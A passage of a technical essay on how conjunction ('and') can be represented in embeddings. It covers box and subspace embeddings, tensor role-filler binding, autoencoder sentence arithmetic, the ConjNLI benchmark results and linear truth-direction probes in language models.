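| Addition | Only if neither part lowers the other's score too far | Yes | No |
| Averaging | Not in general | Yes | For two copies, but not in longer lists |
| Intersection of regions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that each statement is represented by a region instead of a point, and that $A$ entails $B$ when the region of $A$ lies inside that of $B$. Intersection then meets all four conditions. Logicians usually define "and" this way, where a statement's region is the set of situations in which it is true.

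### Order embeddings and boxes

Order embeddings, which Ivan Vendrov and colleagues proposed in 2015, produce this behaviour with points. All coordinates are nonnegative, and $x$ entails $y$ if every coordinate of $x$ is at least as large as the matching coordinate of $y$. The conjunction of two points takes the larger value in each coordinate, so (2, 1) and (1, 3) give (2, 3). Adding them gives (3, 4), which also entails both parts but is stronger than necessary, so addition fails the fourth condition here. Because every two points have a conjunction, the scheme can't represent the fact that nothing is both a dog and a cat.

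Box embeddings, proposed by Luke Vilnis and colleagues in 2018, solve this problem. Each concept is a box with a lower and an upper corner, and the volume of the box represents a probability. Take two invented boxes inside a square with sides of length 1:

| Concept | Lower corner | Upper corner | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in water | (0, 0.2) | (0.6, 1) | 0.48 |
| Is a mammal | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.7) | 0.42 |
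| Both | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.10 |

The lower corner of the intersection takes the larger of the two values in each coordinate, and the upper corner takes the smaller. The result lies inside both original boxes, so anything in it lives in water and is a mammal. Dividing the intersection's area by the area of the "lives in water" box gives a conditional probability of 0.10/0.48, so about 21% of what lives in water is a mammal. Averaging the corners would instead give a box from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.85), with an area of 0.45, which extends outside both originals, so belonging to it guarantees neither property. Two boxes that don't overlap represent properties that exclude each other.

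The boxes in this example describe properties of a single thing, whereas "Dogs and cats need water" is about everything in either category. The sentence therefore requires the union of the boxes for dogs and cats, which is usually not a box, rather than their intersection, which is empty. A system that always maps "and" to intersection would get joined nouns like these wrong even if its boxes represented each category perfectly.

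### Subspaces

A model has to learn box regions through training, whereas *Semantic Operations on an Embedding Space* (Ishibashi, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, defines set operations on existing word vectors. It uses quantum logic, which represents a set as a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is the smallest subspace that contains both, and "not" is the subspace of all vectors at right angles to the original one. In the dissertation's example, "orange" belongs to the intersection of colours and fruits.

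Intersection meets the four conditions here too, but it does not distribute over "or" as conjunction does in ordinary logic. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be three different lines through the origin of a plane. "B or C" is then the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is the line $A$. But $A$ meets each of $B$ and $C$ only at the origin, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" contains only the origin.

Exact intersections are also rare. In a 300-dimensional space, two randomly oriented 50-dimensional subspaces meet only at the origin. "Orange" would be in the intersection if its vector had helped to define both subspaces, but this would only reflect how the subspaces were built. It makes more sense to measure how close a word is to each subspace, and Ishibashi quantifies membership for this purpose.

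Ishibashi reports that the operations worked on a dataset of word sets and improved performance on sentence similarity. However, the similarity method treats a sentence as a set of words, so it does not capture who did what to whom.

### Two statements in one vector

Sums of fillers multiplied by roles do record who did what to whom, but trouble starts when one vector has to hold two statements. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both, the sum for "dogs eat meat and cows eat grass" is

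$$\text{dogs}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{meat}\otimes\text{patient}+\text{cows}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{grass}\otimes\text{patient}$$

The sum for "dogs eat grass and cows eat meat" has the same four terms. Asking for the agent returns dogs plus cows, and asking for the patient returns meat plus grass. Each word still has the right role, but the sum doesn't show which animal eats which food.

Extending Zhang's cones to joined sentences leads to the same problem. There, a sentence lies where the cones of its role-content pairs overlap. "Dogs eat meat and cows eat grass" would lie in the cones for ARG0-dogs, ARG0-cows, the predicate "eat", ARG1-meat and ARG1-grass, and so would "dogs eat grass and cows eat meat". Intersecting the regions of complete statements, rather than those of separate role-content pairs, avoids the confusion because a situation in which dogs eat meat is different from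 one in which they eat grass.

An extra index for each statement repairs the sum. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two different vectors, and multiply each statement by its own:

$$(\text{dogs}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{meat}\otimes\text{patient})\otimes e_1+(\text{cows}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{grass}\otimes\text{patient})\otimes e_2$$

With $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$, this amounts to storing two tables side by side instead of adding them. Subtracting the vector for the sentence with the foods exchanged leaves

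$$(\text{meat}-\text{grass})\otimes\text{patient}\otimes(e_1-e_2)$$

which is zero only if the two foods or the two indices have the same vector.

With this repair, "Cows eat grass and dogs eat meat" gets a different vector from the original sentence because the indices have swapped, and repeating a statement fills a second table. One can build a decoder that ignores these differences, but simply comparing the vectors will no longer show that two conjunctions are equivalent.

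Another option is to multiply each statement by itself. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the vectors of the two statements, then

$$s_1\otimes s_1+s_2\otimes s_2$$

does not depend on their order. It also keeps the pairing, since the first product combines dogs with meat and never with grass. Repetition still doubles a term, though, and the size is a serious obstacle. A statement with 3,000 numbers would need 6,000 with two indices, but nine million when multiplied by itself.

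Ordinary language models can avoid much of this problem because they keep a vector for every token. The binding identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found serve as such an index, with one tag shared by Alice and France and another by Bob and Thailand. A sentence bottleneck lacks these per-token vectors. In Optimus, recovering two statements exactly, with six roles each, would leave only two dimensions for each filler, compared with five for a single statement.

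### Adding sentences in an autoencoder

Zhang added the latent vectors of two sentences in T5VQVAE and expected the result to express the information in both. The first sentence was "animals are likely to have the same color as their environment" and the second was "animals require respiration to survive / use energy". The decoded sum was "animals are likely to survive / to survive in their environment".

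Zhang counts this as a success because "are likely to" and "their environment" come from the first sentence, while "to survive" and the slash come from the second. The slash is punctuation from the corpus, so it is weak evidence of preserved meaning. A conjunction would have to state both that animals tend to match the colour of their surroundings and that they need respiration. The output mentions neither colour nor respiration, so neither input follows from it. It doesn't follow from the inputs either, since needing respiration doesn't make an animal likely to survive. T5VQVAE has combined words from the two sentences into a different claim. Optimus did worse on the same pair, producing "animals have evolved from animals with traits that have an animal instinct".

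The earlier sums in the role-conditioned model had the same fault. Zhang added the vectors for the statements that animals require food and that they require warmth for survival. A conjunction would be "animals require food and warmth for survival", but one sentence decoded near the sum was "animals require shelter to survive". Zhang scored such sums only on whether they kept a role-content pair that both inputs share. Some pairs survived less than half the time, which Zhang attributes partly to the small number of sentences that contain them. Conjunction is harder because it must also keep what the inputs do not share, here food and warmth.

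Some of the failure may lie with the decoders. Most sentences in the corpus are short, so a decoder trained on them has few examples of two statements joined by "and". One could check this by encoding a ready-made conjunction and decoding it without any arithmetic. If the conjunction comes back intact but the sum still produces a blend, addition is the wrong operation. It would then be worth training a small function to predict the vector of the joined sentence from the vectors of its parts, and testing it on new pairs.

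### ConjNLI and the neglected connective

Models can also mishandle "and" when nobody edits their vectors. In *ConjNLI*, Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) tested this with 1,623 sentence pairs based on Wikipedia. They made the pairs by removing, adding or replacing one of the joined parts of a sentence, and two experts judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, someone who is "a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party" is a member of the Democratic Party, but a member of the Democratic Party may not be a Worcester resident.

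The dataset includes many cases where "and" can't be expanded into separate statements. If an album's total running time is "9 minutes and 9 seconds", the total is not literally 9 minutes. If floods and landslides killed 3,185 people in total, the landslides alone did not kill that many.

RoBERTa, trained on the general inference collection MNLI, scored about 88% on MNLI's development set but 65.5% on the ConjNLI test set, where always answering "neither" would have scored 46.7%. On ConjNLI's development set, RoBERTa scored 68% where the conjunction followed the rules of logic and 58% where it didn't. Adding vectors from a model trained to label semantic roles raised the test score only to 66.3%. This fits the observation that role labels don't show whether a joined argument can be split.

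A small follow-up by Saha and colleagues is more revealing than the scores. They replaced "and" with "either ... or" in 100 examples. If someone received a bachelor's degree in 1967 and a PhD in 1973, then they received the bachelor's degree in 1967. This no longer follows with "either ... or". RoBERTa had answered most of the "and" examples correctly, but it changed none of its answers after the switch. It had apparently learned that a sentence follows if all its words occur in the premise.

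Training on automatically generated examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ConjNLI to 67.9%. The same method, with suitable training data, raised its score on an older set of template sentences with logical "and" from 41.5% to 99.8%. A model that has learned only a narrow pattern can therefore appear to handle conjunction when tested on templates. RoBERTa is old, so its scores don't indicate how well current models do. Changing only the connective is still a good control.

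### Truth directions

More recent work looks for the truth value of a conjunction in a language model's internal vectors. Researchers feed the model true and false sentences, take the model's vector at each sentence's last token, and train a probe to separate the two groups. If a linear probe succeeds, they call the direction it uses a truth direction. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

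Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the classes of animals. Earlier probes had failed on sentences with "not", and they explained why by approximating the vector of a statement as

$$\hat a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector for the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the sum of the two. If $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,1)$, this sum is (1, 1), while the direction from false to true in negated sentences is (1, −1), at a right angle to it.

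Bürger and colleagues then tested sentences of the form "It is the case both that ... and that ...". A direction learned from affirmative and negated statements also separated true conjunctions from false ones, and adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the training data improved the separation only slightly. Two main directions still described most of the truth-related variation, but a little additional structure appeared. When they removed these two directions and trained a new one on statements about cities, it worked for conjunctions on other topics only if the training data also included conjunctions.

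In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B. All four kinds of probe, trained on single statements, generalized to conjunctions and disjunctions, and did better with conjunctions on three of the topics. But the paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. A probe that reads only the second half of each conjunction would have an AUROC of 0.83 if the three ways for a conjunction to be false were equally common.

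Even a perfect AUROC would not show that the model has applied "and". A direction that simply adds up how many parts are true gives the following scores:

| Parts that are true | Score | "Both ... and" | "Either ... or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | true | true |
| One | 1 | false | true |
| None | 0 | false | false |

The score doesn't depend on the connective, yet its AUROC is 1 for both conjunctions and disjunctions, because true sentences of each kind always score higher than false ones. A stricter test uses the same cut-off for both kinds. When exactly one part is true, a sentence with "both" should score below the cut-off and one with "either" above it. RoBERTa failed to make this distinction. Bürger and colleagues partly addressed it by also measuring the accuracy of a classifier fitted only to simple statements. This classifier did better on conjunctions and disjunctions than ordinary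 logistic regression, but only the sentences with exactly one true part would show whether it distinguishes the two connectives.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines all layers of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single facts worked well on conjunctions. It also worked for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which is true if and only if both cities are in France.

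Transfer failed on the five-city lists, where a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues attribute such failures to the need to track intermediate results, and acknowledge that the harder sentences are also longer. The additive score could also explain the failure. "Exactly 2" is false if the true number is 1 or 3, so no single cut-off on a running total can separate true from false. If the direction added up true parts, we would expect both the success with two cities and the failure with five, though nobody has tested this directly.

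The truth direction also depends on the layer and the prompt. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe for single facts classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a single fact, a negated fact or a conjunction made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. Success at one layer with one prompt is therefore weak evidence for a general operation.

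### Testing which parts belong together

Truth directions can't detect the mixing problem, because one number for "true" doesn't record who eats what. Substitution can't detect it either. Adding (wolves − dogs) ⊗ agent to the sum for "dogs eat meat and cows eat grass" gives exactly the code's vector for "wolves eat meat and cows eat grass". The edit meets the algebraic criterion, but the vector doesn't show whether the wolves eat meat or grass.

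To expose the problem, a test needs conjunctions that use the same words in the same roles and differ only in which words they pair. The decoder should have to write both statements or answer what the dogs eat. Natural pairs make this too easy, because a decoder that has lost the pairing can still guess that dogs eat meat. If "dogs eat grass and cows eat meat" appears as often as "dogs eat meat and cows eat grass", such guesses are right half the time. With three statements and three foods, assigning the foods at random gets all three right one time in six.

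Sentences like "dogs and cows eat meat" are a useful comparison because they have two agents but only one food, so a model can't swap foods between agents. If a model also fails on these sentences, its latent vector may be too small, or its decoder may be unable to produce joined sentences. If it reproduces them but still swaps the foods in sentences with two, it has preserved the roles but not which statement each filler belongs to.
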